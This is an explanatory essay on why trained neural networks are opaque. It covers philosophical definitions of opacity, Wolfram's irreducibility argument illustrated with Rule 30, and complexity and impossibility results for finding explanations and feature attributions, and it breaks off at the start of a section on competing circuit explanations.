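# The opacity of black-box AI models: epistemic instrument or flaw?

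## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the facts that matter to why it gave its result. Philosophers of science developed the idea for computer simulations, but much of the debate now concerns artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and a growing share of scientific software. People often call a neural network a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can record but whose inner workings nobody understands or everybody has agreed to ignore. The label seems odd at first, because anyone who has the network's file can print every number in it.

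Processes with a visible start and end but a hidden middle are much older than computers. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of "sympathy", for centuries the name of a supposed mechanism in nature and in the mind. People could see its beginning and end but not how it worked. Our own brains are another example. A neural network is unusual because we can inspect the middle, yet doing so still does not explain the result.

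### Weights and training

A neural network performs many simple calculations in units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total on, usually after a further simple operation such as replacing negative totals with zero. Researchers often use "weights" to mean all the adjustable numbers, including the biases.

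The philosophers Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use a textbook network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two units in a middle layer and nine adjustable numbers are enough. One setting that works is this:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
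y = h₁ − 2h₂

Inputs of 0 and 1 make h₁ equal to 1 and h₂ equal to 0, so the output y is 1. Two ones make h₁ equal to 2 and h₂ equal to 1, so y is 0. Two zeros make all three values 0. Suppose someone sees only the nine numbers that define the network: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. Few people would see from these what the network does. With a little work they could find an explanation that is not among the numbers themselves: h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is nonzero only when there are two, and in that case the last step cancels the count. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, likewise observes that a person could inspect all of a small network and still not know, at first, what the single units contribute.

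In practice nobody sets the weights by hand. Training begins with more or less random weights and a stock of examples. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. A procedure called backpropagation then computes, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

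θ′ = θ − εg

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient (the list of those computed slopes, averaged over a small batch of examples) and ε for the size of the step. The program repeats this update many times. A programmer can explain every symbol in the rule, but she can't tell from the rule where the weights will end up or what they will then be doing. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but leave the values of the weights, and with them much of the solution, to training.

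A language model with 7 billion weights is small by present standards, yet a person who read one weight a second without sleeping would need about 222 years to get through it, and would still not know why it gave a particular answer. Reading faster would not help, as Creel shows with an image classifier in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Given the image and the weights of a fairly small network, an observer can trace the response of every unit and correctly predict the final label, but still cannot tell why the network gets such images right or how much each unit contributed. Zednik notes that networks often form representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto single weights, and that developers, who have all the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

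### Opaque to whom?

Most later writers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity is therefore relative to an agent and a time. The same network may be opaque to a customer and less so to an engineer, and what is opaque today may not be so next year. Much depends on the word "relevant", which Humphreys leaves open. He remarks that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output or some other element, and for many agents single weights do not meet that criterion.

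Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all its relevant elements. He thinks most large computations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could examine and justify every step.

Boge and Grünke add a third level, fundamental opacity, which holds when no agent of any kind can know all the relevant elements. They write the three conditions in logical notation, and the conditions differ in which agents and times they cover. For plain opacity, one agent lacks some relevant fact at one time. For essential opacity, that agent lacks some relevant fact at every time, as long as its nature stays the same (they mention that human enhancement could conceivably change it). For fundamental opacity, every agent lacks some relevant fact at every time. This formulation is slightly weaker than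 Humphreys's, since an agent may never learn a fact that it could have learned.

To test whether a neural network's opacity is fundamental, Boge and Grünke use the demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an intelligence like ours but vastly greater. A trained network is an algorithm with fixed steps, and the demon could work through all of them. The network's opacity therefore depends on who is looking and is not fundamental. They take a candidate for fundamental opacity from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

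Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, asks whether Humphreys's notion accounts for the problems that scientists report, such as trouble predicting what a model will do. He finds that it is a partial cause, and that another is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. The nine-number network supports him, because an observer who knew every step of its calculation would still be missing something until she had the description in terms of counting ones. One can save Humphreys's definition by including such descriptions among the "relevant elements", but then it is less certain that the model would be transparent to the demon, because working through every step does not by itself supply them.

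A separate dispute is whether humans could ever overcome the opacity of large networks. Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as impossible in practice, because time, money and computing power are limited. On this reading, better tools would reduce the opacity.

### One refused loan, several kinds of opacity

Zednik's running example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone. Suppose a bank enters an applicant's income, date of birth and address into a network trained on data about earlier borrowers, gets a high risk score, and refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why and gets no answer, the remedy depends on why no answer is available.

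In 2016 Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its source: secrecy, lack of skill, and the scale at which machine learning works. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* draws on her work to argue that policy should take the source into account, and the loan example shows why. If the bank knows the grounds for its decision but keeps them secret, a law that compels disclosure solves the problem. If the bank has published everything but the applicant cannot read code, he needs an expert's help rather than more disclosure. But even an expert with full access may fail to understand the decision, because the network combines many small influences in a way that doesn't match how people reason. In that case the bank must find a method that explains the network, or use a simpler model.

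Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what skilled people can fail to know. She distinguishes three forms of transparency.

*Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that leads from input to output. Machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. The bank's engineers know the training algorithm thoroughly, but if they cannot say how the score depends on income and address, they do not know the algorithm it produced.

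*Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The code can contain errors even when the algorithm is right. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. A bank could check its scoring program the same way, by having another team write a second version independently.

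*Run* transparency is knowledge of one particular execution of a program, including its hardware and data. Creel's examples include balloon-borne telescopes whose stored data is corrupted by cosmic rays, and reoffending risk scores based on arrest records in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. Reading the algorithm or the code would not expose either fault. If a clerk left a digit out of the applicant's income, someone would need to check a log of the inputs to catch the error.

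Creel argues that having one of these forms of transparency does not guarantee having another. Humphreys had supposed that a person who could break a process into acceptable steps would also grasp the algorithm. Creel disagrees, because one can nearly always follow a program function by function without learning how the steps together produce the result.

Anders Søgaard divides functional opacity into two kinds. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it turns a given input into a given output. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. A network can be training-opaque without being inference-opaque. One with only two weights is easy to follow when it runs, but if those weights depend on the order of thousands of training examples and nobody recorded that order, no one can reconstruct how training produced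 them. The applicant who wants to know what counted against him has a question about inference. A regulator who suspects that prejudiced lending decisions from twenty years ago shaped the model has a question about training, which even an excellent explanation of the applicant's score might not answer. She needs the old data and a record of how the developers used it.

### Three claims about opacity as an instrument

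Scientists and companies use opaque models every day, and some writers consider the opacity itself part of the models' value. The phrase "opacity is an instrument" can refer to three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a model can be *useful despite its opacity*. The standard example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Boge reports that about 300,000 structures are known from experiment and over 200 million have been predicted. Why a protein folds as it does remains an open question. The claim holds only if people can establish that the outputs are reliable without knowing how they arise, for instance by comparing predictions with laboratory measurements. New cases must also resemble those already checked, and an answer without reasons must be enough for the purpose. It may be enough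 for a biologist who needs a shape to start from, but it is not enough for the refused applicant, even if the bank can prove that its scores predict defaults very well.

A second claim is that *gaining power means accepting opacity*. Zednik describes machine learning as a method that finds subtle solutions people would miss, but that people then don't understand. Boge and Grünke give an example from particle physics, a comparison that Baldi and colleagues published in 2014. The task was to tell simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle from background collisions with the same end products. Networks with five hidden layers, trained on 2.6 million examples and given nearly raw measurements, beat both networks with a single hidden layer and boosted decision trees (large weighted collections of yes-or-no rules). They did so even when the other models also received the quantities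 that physicists had worked out by hand.

Boge and Grünke conclude that the gain means losing some "(immediate) insight" into how the physical variables are related. The comparison supports that, but it does not show that accuracy generally requires opacity, since the methods that performed worse are also hard to understand. A single understandable model that performed equally well on a task would refute the stronger claim for that task. The claim also requires the loss of insight to be permanent, which the word "immediate" leaves in doubt. Boge himself reports a later study in which physicists learned what their network had been relying on by removing selected quantities from the data and seeing it fail.

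The boldest claim is that opacity is *useful in itself*. This is true only if, given two models with identical outputs, users do better with the one they don't understand than with the one they do. Some familiar cases seem to support the claim, but what helps people in them is being free to ignore the details. High-level programming languages hide the machine code beneath them, and Creel grants that this makes programs easier to read and write, though it also causes silent errors when a built-in function doesn't do what the programmer assumes. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that scientists who use any model accept some opacity in the parts they judge irrelevant. A programmer who can look up the hidden details when something goes wrong is still free to ignore them the rest of the time.

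Opacity through secrecy is a better candidate for an epistemic instrument. If applicants knew the bank's exact scoring rule, they could tailor their answers to it, and the scores would become less predictive. The applicants' ignorance therefore helps keep the scores useful, but the bank gains nothing from failing to understand its own model. To defend the claim that opacity due to scale is an instrument, one would have to name a task that people perform worse once they understand the network they are using.

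## Why might the workings of deep networks stay beyond human understanding?

Boge's physicists eventually found out what their network had relied on, so their loss of insight was temporary. Some writers think that with large networks the loss is permanent. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued this in his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, and the policy writer Dean Ball took up the argument in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Neither numbers his premises, but their shared reasoning is roughly as follows.

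1. Training searches a very large space of possible computations and keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not a person could follow it.
2. Most of the computations it finds are computationally irreducible, meaning that no route to their result is much shorter than running them.
3. A person understands a computation only through an account much shorter than the computation itself.
4. So people cannot fully understand what a typical trained network does.
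5. Restricting training to computations that people can understand would shut out the irreducible ones, and much of the network's power with them.
6. So people cannot remove the inscrutability and keep the power.

Both writers leave the third premise unstated, though a good deal depends on it.

### Whatever works

Wolfram's evidence comes from toy systems simple enough to draw. He builds them from cellular automata, which are rows of cells updated by a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its immediate neighbours. In one experiment, the goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Every position in a grid follows one of two such rules. A program switches the rule at one random position, keeps the change if the result is no worse, and tries again.

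The program reaches the target readily, but in different ways on different runs. In most of the finished grids, Wolfram can find no mechanism, only a complicated pattern that happens to stop on time. After 50,000 such changes, another grid came close to computing a simple numerical function, again without a mechanism he could identify. He thinks that neural networks come about in the same way, and compares training to building a wall from whatever stones lie around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were there. Similarly, one can trace every step of a trained network without arriving at what he calls a "global human-level explanation".

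He concludes from this that if engineers want to guarantee in advance what a system will do, they must keep it reducible, which prevents it from using the full range of computation.

Ball reaches a similar view by drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, for whom an emergent order results from human action but not human design. Markets are the usual example, and Ball adds crystals, brains and biological evolution. He includes neural networks because developers grow them more than they design them. He thinks such orders are almost always inscrutable because they come out of a long search for what works.

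But something nobody designed can still have a short description. Crystals are on Ball's own list, and a crystallographer can describe one by a small repeating unit and a few symmetries. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) contains an inference similar to Ball's, that nobody can know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm developed autonomously in training. Yet physiologists know that the heart is a pump, even though nobody designed it.

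Ball gives a better reason, which doesn't depend on where networks come from. The world contains far more facts than a model has weights, so the model must compress what it learns, partly by using one unit for several unrelated concepts. Ball considers this compression to be the network's intelligence. A model with a separate unit for every fact might be easy to read, but it would be little more than a copy of its training data.

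A reader on Hyperdimensional objected that emergent orders adapt themselves, whereas a trained network is a fixed calculation. Ball answered that such a network is still an emergent order, though "a kind of frozen" one, and compared it with genes, many of which do several unrelated things and have no function a person could neatly name. His case then depends on how tangled the finished network is, which researchers have to find out by examining it.

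### One black cell, two rules

Cellular automata also provide the standard illustration of irreducibility. Write 1 for a black cell and 0 for a white one. Two well-known rules compute each new cell from the row above it:

Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right
Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Like the nine-number network, XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, while OR gives 1 when at least one is. Both rules produce a triangle from a single black cell.

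| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. XOR is addition that keeps only the remainder after division by 2, so the rule reproduces Pascal's triangle, in which every number is the sum of the two above it, with black for odd numbers and white for even ones (and a white cell between neighbours). The cell i places to the right of the centre at step t is

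C(t, (t + i)/2) mod 2

when t + i is even, and white otherwise. C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. It is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of k also occurs in the binary form of n, a result known as Lucas' theorem. Take the cell 40 places to the right at step 1,000. Here k is 520, or 512 + 8, and 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, which includes both, so the cell is black. Two places further on, k is 521, which needs a 1 that 1,000 lacks, so that cell is white. Running the rule instead would take about a million cell updates.

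Nobody knows a comparable formula for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The obstacle is the rule's OR operation, which in arithmetic modulo 2 requires multiplying two cells together, so the effects of different cells don't simply add up.

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered a total of $30,000 for answers to whether this column ever begins to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. He reported that the first billion cells do not become periodic and that 500,025,038 of them are black, but neither fact proves how the column behaves in the long run.

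The questions were apparently still open in September 2026. Erica Jen had shown in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) shows that no column can end in an unbroken run of one colour. Condrey notes that this does not resolve the first prize problem, because it does not rule out repeating patterns of period two or more. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) proves results about the triangle's diagonals but does not settle how the centre column behaves.

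Nobody has found a shortcut for Rule 30 or proved that none exists. Even if the answer to the third question is yes, a shortcut could still exist. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes about n² updates, so a method whose effort grew in proportion to n would be consistent with that answer and would take about a million times less work for the millionth cell.

Apparent randomness is weak evidence that a process has no simple pattern or shortcut. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column seems random until step 251, then stays one colour for at least a million steps. He also recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that computing a distant digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this, although the effort still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

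Parts of Rule 30 do have shortcuts. Nersissian gives a formula for the cells seven places in from the right-hand edge of the triangle. At step n such a cell is

C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) mod 2

At step 1,000 only the middle term is odd, so the cell is black, and along this diagonal the colours repeat every 32 steps. Nersissian distinguishes the effort of using such a formula from the effort of finding it, which may be great. Wolfram calls regions like this pockets of reducibility, and he holds that every irreducible system contains some.

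### From Rule 30 to a neural network

Rule 30 and a neural network are hard to understand for nearly opposite reasons. Rule 30 fits on one line, but its result after many steps is hard to work out. A computer can quickly run a network's fixed number of layers to get its answer, but the network's "rule" consists of billions of numbers, and nobody has a good description of what they do. Irreducibility rules out a faster way to get the answer, but a person can have the answer and still lack an explanation. Creel's observer, for example, predicted every label without knowing why the classifier worked.

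Wolfram's defenders can reply that a summary from which one could work out all the network's outputs would itself be a shortcut, so if there are no shortcuts, there are no such summaries. That is correct for summaries that determine every output exactly, but most scientific explanations do less than that. The third premise is plausible only for complete understanding.

A further reason for doubt is that useful networks generalise. Suppose a network answers 10,000 new yes-or-no questions and gets 95 per cent right, and suppose that some short rule yields the correct answers. One can then describe the network's answers by stating the rule and listing the 500 exceptions. An efficient list costs, per answer, about

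−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

or some 2,900 bits in all, whereas answers without any pattern would need 10,000. So at least part of what the network does must be compressible. Wolfram comes close to granting this when he writes that machine learning will typically fail at a task that is itself irreducible. The tasks at which it succeeds, on his account, are those where many different programs do more or less the right thing.

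Defenders can reasonably reply that there may be no short rule for the correct answers; nobody has written one for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. The calculation also compresses the network's outputs, which may reveal little about how it produces them. "Dies out after 50 steps" describes the behaviour of Wolfram's grids in five words without making their workings any easier to understand. Ball could add that the weights are already the compressed description, and that a well-compressed file looks like noise.

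However, networks are not compressed that tightly. When Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to a limited set of values, it still worked, and he notes that engineers have found the same with large ones. The original weights were therefore more precise than they needed to be, though rounding them doesn't make a network easier to understand. A network that generalises must contain some regularity, but that regularity may not take a form a person can understand.

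Wolfram's own experiment counts against the claim that making a system understandable would make it less powerful. He notes that a person can deliberately hit the 50-step target by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot. This solution works exactly as well as the tangled ones, but random changes normally miss it, so the complexity came from the search procedure rather than the task. Wolfram allows that reducible solutions might also exist for practical tasks, but he doubts that training could reach them, and he thinks it unlikely that a training method restricted to understandable solutions would have had the same successes. For translation or conversation, nobody can point to a hand-built program of equal quality, so his view remains a reasonable conjecture there and has to be tested task by task by comparing accuracy.

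Irreducible detail can also coexist with simple laws. Nobody can follow every molecular collision in a gas, but engineers can calculate its pressure from its temperature and volume. Rule 30 has laws of this kind. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if a fair coin decides the colour of every cell in the first row, each cell at every later step is black with probability exactly one half. Its proof relies on a lemma that is false in general (a coin combined with itself by XOR always gives 0), but the result is correct and can be shown without a simulation. For any stretch of the new row, once the two rightmost of the cells above that influence it are chosen, the rule fixes the others one by one, moving left. Every stretch therefore has exactly four possible predecessors, so if all colour patterns of a given length were equally likely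 before the step, they are equally likely after it. The result does not determine the colour of a particular cell in a run that starts from one black cell.

Wolfram himself makes the gas comparison and calls the pockets of reducibility a loophole in his argument, though he doubts they will be the ones we want. Large training runs do produce smooth, regular curves, but he suspects such regularities may reveal as little about the processing inside as an EEG does about a person's thoughts. The gas laws are enough for an engineer who wants to know the pressure, but a refused loan applicant wants to know about one decision, which is more like asking where a single molecule went.

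The practical importance of this limit depends on whether networks can be explained well enough without being explained perfectly. Ball expects diligent engineering to make them fairly predictable, "maybe even very predictable". He allows that they may be "interpretable enough" for regulators, auditors and lawyers, and he told a reader on Hyperdimensional that interpretability research may take us as far as we need. But he thinks perfect explainability may be unattainable, and he concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well".

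That is hard to dispute if taken literally. But the US Senate roadmap that Ball criticises refers to cases where the law requires "a clear understanding" of how a system operates, not a perfect one, and it lists testing and evaluation beside explainability. For a loan, a clear understanding might mean knowing which facts about the applicant changed the score and by how much. The six-step argument concerns complete understanding, so it cannot show that this more limited kind is out of reach.

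The defenders' best reply is that what remains unexplained may include the part that matters. Ball cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who worries that a network's rarest features may stay hidden, and a regulator may care most about a failure that occurs once in a million cases. Whether an explanation is good enough for her then depends on where its gaps are, and she can't learn that just from knowing that some gaps will always remain.

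### Is training the part that stays opaque?

*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces the permanent opacity to gradient descent, the training method that lowers the loss in repeated small steps. Researchers can explain their choice of architecture and loss function, but they cannot foresee what kind of solution the descent will settle on, and they find out only afterwards what features the network has learned. The paper calls this "essential opacity" and cites surprises such as grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its examples rather suddenly starts to get new cases right much later in training.

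*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the trained network is opaque and the training is transparent, since students taking a first class in machine learning often have to program parts of it themselves. The two papers use "training" differently. In one it means the update rule, and in the other it means the path that the weights take over many thousands of updates. That path resembles Rule 30 much more closely than a finished network does, because it too comes from applying a short, known rule over and over. If any part of deep learning is irreducible, the path is a natural candidate.

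Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give a more detailed reason to expect trouble there. They treat training as a complex system like the weather or an ecosystem, and illustrate one feature of such systems with a formula from population biology:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The tenth value is about 0.530 when the starting value is 0.51, and about 0.996 when it is 0.52. Training is sensitive to its starting point in a looser sense. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network failed to train at all when researchers drew its initial weights from one bell curve, but trained successfully when they drew them from another that differed in a single parameter. Training also involves feedback, because each weight's next change depends on all the other weights and in turn affects how they change. Since these features are essential to how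 networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

The caution is appropriate, because some of the work Stein and Raidl cite also explains part of what happens. Researchers traced certain training failures to saturated units. The output of these units hardly changes when their input does, so training barely adjusts the weights feeding them. This explains in general terms why some starting points fail, without anyone having to follow individual weights. Stein and Raidl themselves note that coarse-grained laws are still possible in systems with feedback. For example, ecologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey without predicting any single hunt.

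Researchers have begun to find laws of this sort for training. At the so-called edge of stability, the weights oscillate instead of moving smoothly downhill, which *The Opacity of Descent* counts among the phenomena that defeat intuition. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* averages out the oscillation and describes the smoothed path with a differential equation. In experiments, this gave numerically accurate predictions of where the weights would go over long stretches of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that work like this is becoming a "mechanics" of learning, whereas Wolfram expects machine learning to have no general science of the traditional mathematical kind. The LessWrong post *thoughts on learning mechanics* adds that researchers already know the microscopic laws of training and can measure everything, so the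 central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity".

Even if researchers could predict the path that training takes through the weights, they would not know from it what the trained network will do. *The Opacity of Descent* describes this lack of foresight. Researchers can still learn afterwards which features a network has acquired, as the paper acknowledges, so it is too strong to call the opacity "essential" in Humphreys's sense, which requires that people could never know the relevant facts. A developer who wants to know what behaviours a model will pick up before starting an expensive training run needs foresight, while a bank that examines the finished model before using it can manage without it.

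## Do mathematical results rule out a complete explanation?

Researchers have proved some limits on explaining trained networks, though nobody has proved that the networks are computationally irreducible. None of these theorems shows that a network lacks a complete explanation. Some show that the shortest explanation can take impractically long to find. Others show that people cannot get the answers they want from a popular kind of summary, or that several explanations can pass the same tests. Each theorem relies on a precise definition of "explanation", so its practical importance depends on whether anyone needs that kind of explanation.

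### How long does it take to find an explanation?

Suppose a bank's network takes 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and refuses exactly those who have neither a job nor a guarantor, though nobody at the bank has noticed this. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines several questions about such a refusal. The *smallest sufficient reason* is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. Here that set is the missing job and the missing guarantor. The *minimum change* is the smallest number of facts that would have to differ for the bank to accept the applicant, which here is one. *Counting completions* means holding some facts fixed, varying the rest in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting applications the network accepts. If only the missing job is held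 fixed, it accepts half.

Someone who knows the rule can give these answers at once, but someone who has only the network must search for them. With 30 facts, 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) sets of facts might be the smallest sufficient reason, and testing one set may require trying every combination of the facts outside it. A computer can still do this for 30 facts, but each additional fact doubles the number of sets. With 60 facts, a computer that tested a million sets a second would need about 36,500 years.

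A cleverer method might avoid most of that work, so Barceló and colleagues ask whether any fast method exists. A method is fast here if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of facts sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
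| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a fast method for any of the problems that the table labels "complete". A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for finding solutions would also provide a fast way to solve every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

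Finding the minimum change is hard for neural networks because they can represent any logical formula. The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the nine-number network outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as AND. The unit max(0, 1 − x) swaps 0 and 1, so it acts as NOT. One can quickly combine such units into a network that outputs 1 only for solutions to a given logic puzzle. A fast method for finding the minimum change for any network would therefore also give a fast way to solve any such puzzle.

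Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, although people usually regard small ones as a standard example of a transparent model. Counting completions is as hard for linear models as for neural networks, at least by this classification. The table therefore doesn't simply rank models by how opaque they are. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and these results support their caution.

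Similar problems arise inside the network. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units, and the connections between them, that researchers single out as responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, consider the search for a circuit of limited size that still gives the network's output when all other units are removed. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every input. The search remains hard even in shallow networks. Settling for an approximation doesn't help in the worst case either, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest possible one.

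Some related problems are easy, though, such as finding a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output. A researcher can find one by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most about 1,000 runs. The circuit may contain superfluous units, but the researcher knows one place where an intervention will change the output. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method for finding circuits gives interesting results because it in effect solves this easier problem.

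These theorems describe the worst case. They imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but the networks in the proofs encode logic problems, and training might never produce networks like them. Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true often work well in practice, although that problem is also NP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that some circuit searches can be translated into it. They doubt that searching trained networks is generally this easy, because existing search methods often produce conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since methods would also conflict if a network contained several correct circuits.

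*Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that, when a neural network is involved, the questions stay in the same complexity classes even when they exclude unrealistic inputs, such as an applicant who has no job but draws a salary.

Approximation helps more with counting than the theorems might suggest. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number of accepted completions to within a chosen percentage of the true number for every network. But a bank that runs its network on 10,000 random completions will usually learn the share accepted to within one percentage point, however large the network is. It will learn almost nothing about rare failures, because if the network wrongly accepts one application in a million, the sample has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

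If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, neither better tools nor more intelligent researchers will remove these limits. But the limits only rule out a fast method that finds the *smallest* explanation for *every* network. A refused applicant loses little if his explanation contains one more fact than necessary.

### What can attribution scores tell an applicant?

Practitioners rarely attempt such exact searches. They more often compute *feature attributions*, which give each input a score for its part in the output. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the model's output for one case with its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or an input of all zeros. Both are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to that difference:

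φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φ₁ to φₚ are the scores of the p inputs, f(x) is the output for the case in question, and E[f(X)] is the average output on the baseline. Both methods are also *linear*, meaning that when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

These seem reasonable things to want from a score. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores with both properties need not tell users how the model would respond to a change. One input is enough to show why. Suppose two models turn income, in thousands, into an approval score, and the baseline is an income of zero:

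Model A: 0.012 × income
Model B: 0.02 × income up to 40, then 0.02 lower for each further thousand

At an income of 50 both models output 0.6, and at zero both output 0. Completeness therefore requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 in both. If the applicant's income rises to 60, model A's output increases to 0.72 and model B's falls to 0.40. An applicant who takes the positive attribution as a reason to earn more will be right about model A but wrong about model B.

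Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always construct such cases. For any way of responding to income near 50 and any number, there is a model that responds in that way and in which income receives exactly that attribution. An analyst might try to tell from the attributions alone whether a model's output rises or falls with income. If her rule recognises every falling model with a probability of at least 0.9, it cannot guarantee a probability above 0.1 of recognising a rising one. She could get the same guarantees by ignoring the attributions and randomly guessing "falling" nine times out of ten.

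The proof assumes that the input can vary over a range and that the baseline extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to include some that behave one way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, so their attributions are reliable.

The theorem is about guarantees for a whole class of models, so attributions might still work for the networks that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared what the attributions implied with what the networks did when the inputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tabular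 data, but were no better than guessing on images.

A bank can avoid the problem by asking the model directly. It can enter the same application with a higher income and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such trials it takes to discover whether moving one input by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, then n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of

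1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials detect it about 92 per cent of the time. The cost rises steeply when inputs can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90 per cent. So this approach suits an applicant's question about his income better than a search for any combination of facts that might matter.

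*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions. It shows that attributions to single inputs can fail even when a model depends on just one group of correlated inputs, but it also has a positive result for attributions to groups. For example, in the function "exactly one of x and y", the effect of either input depends entirely on the other. A better program for computing SHAP can't avoid these limits, because they follow from how the attributions are defined. But people don't have to use one number per input to answer every question, and a bank that stops doing so gives up very little.

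### Can two explanations of one behaviour both be right?

The nine-number network computes "exactly one" by counting the ones and cancelling the count when there are two. A different circuit, with as many units, does the same job another way:

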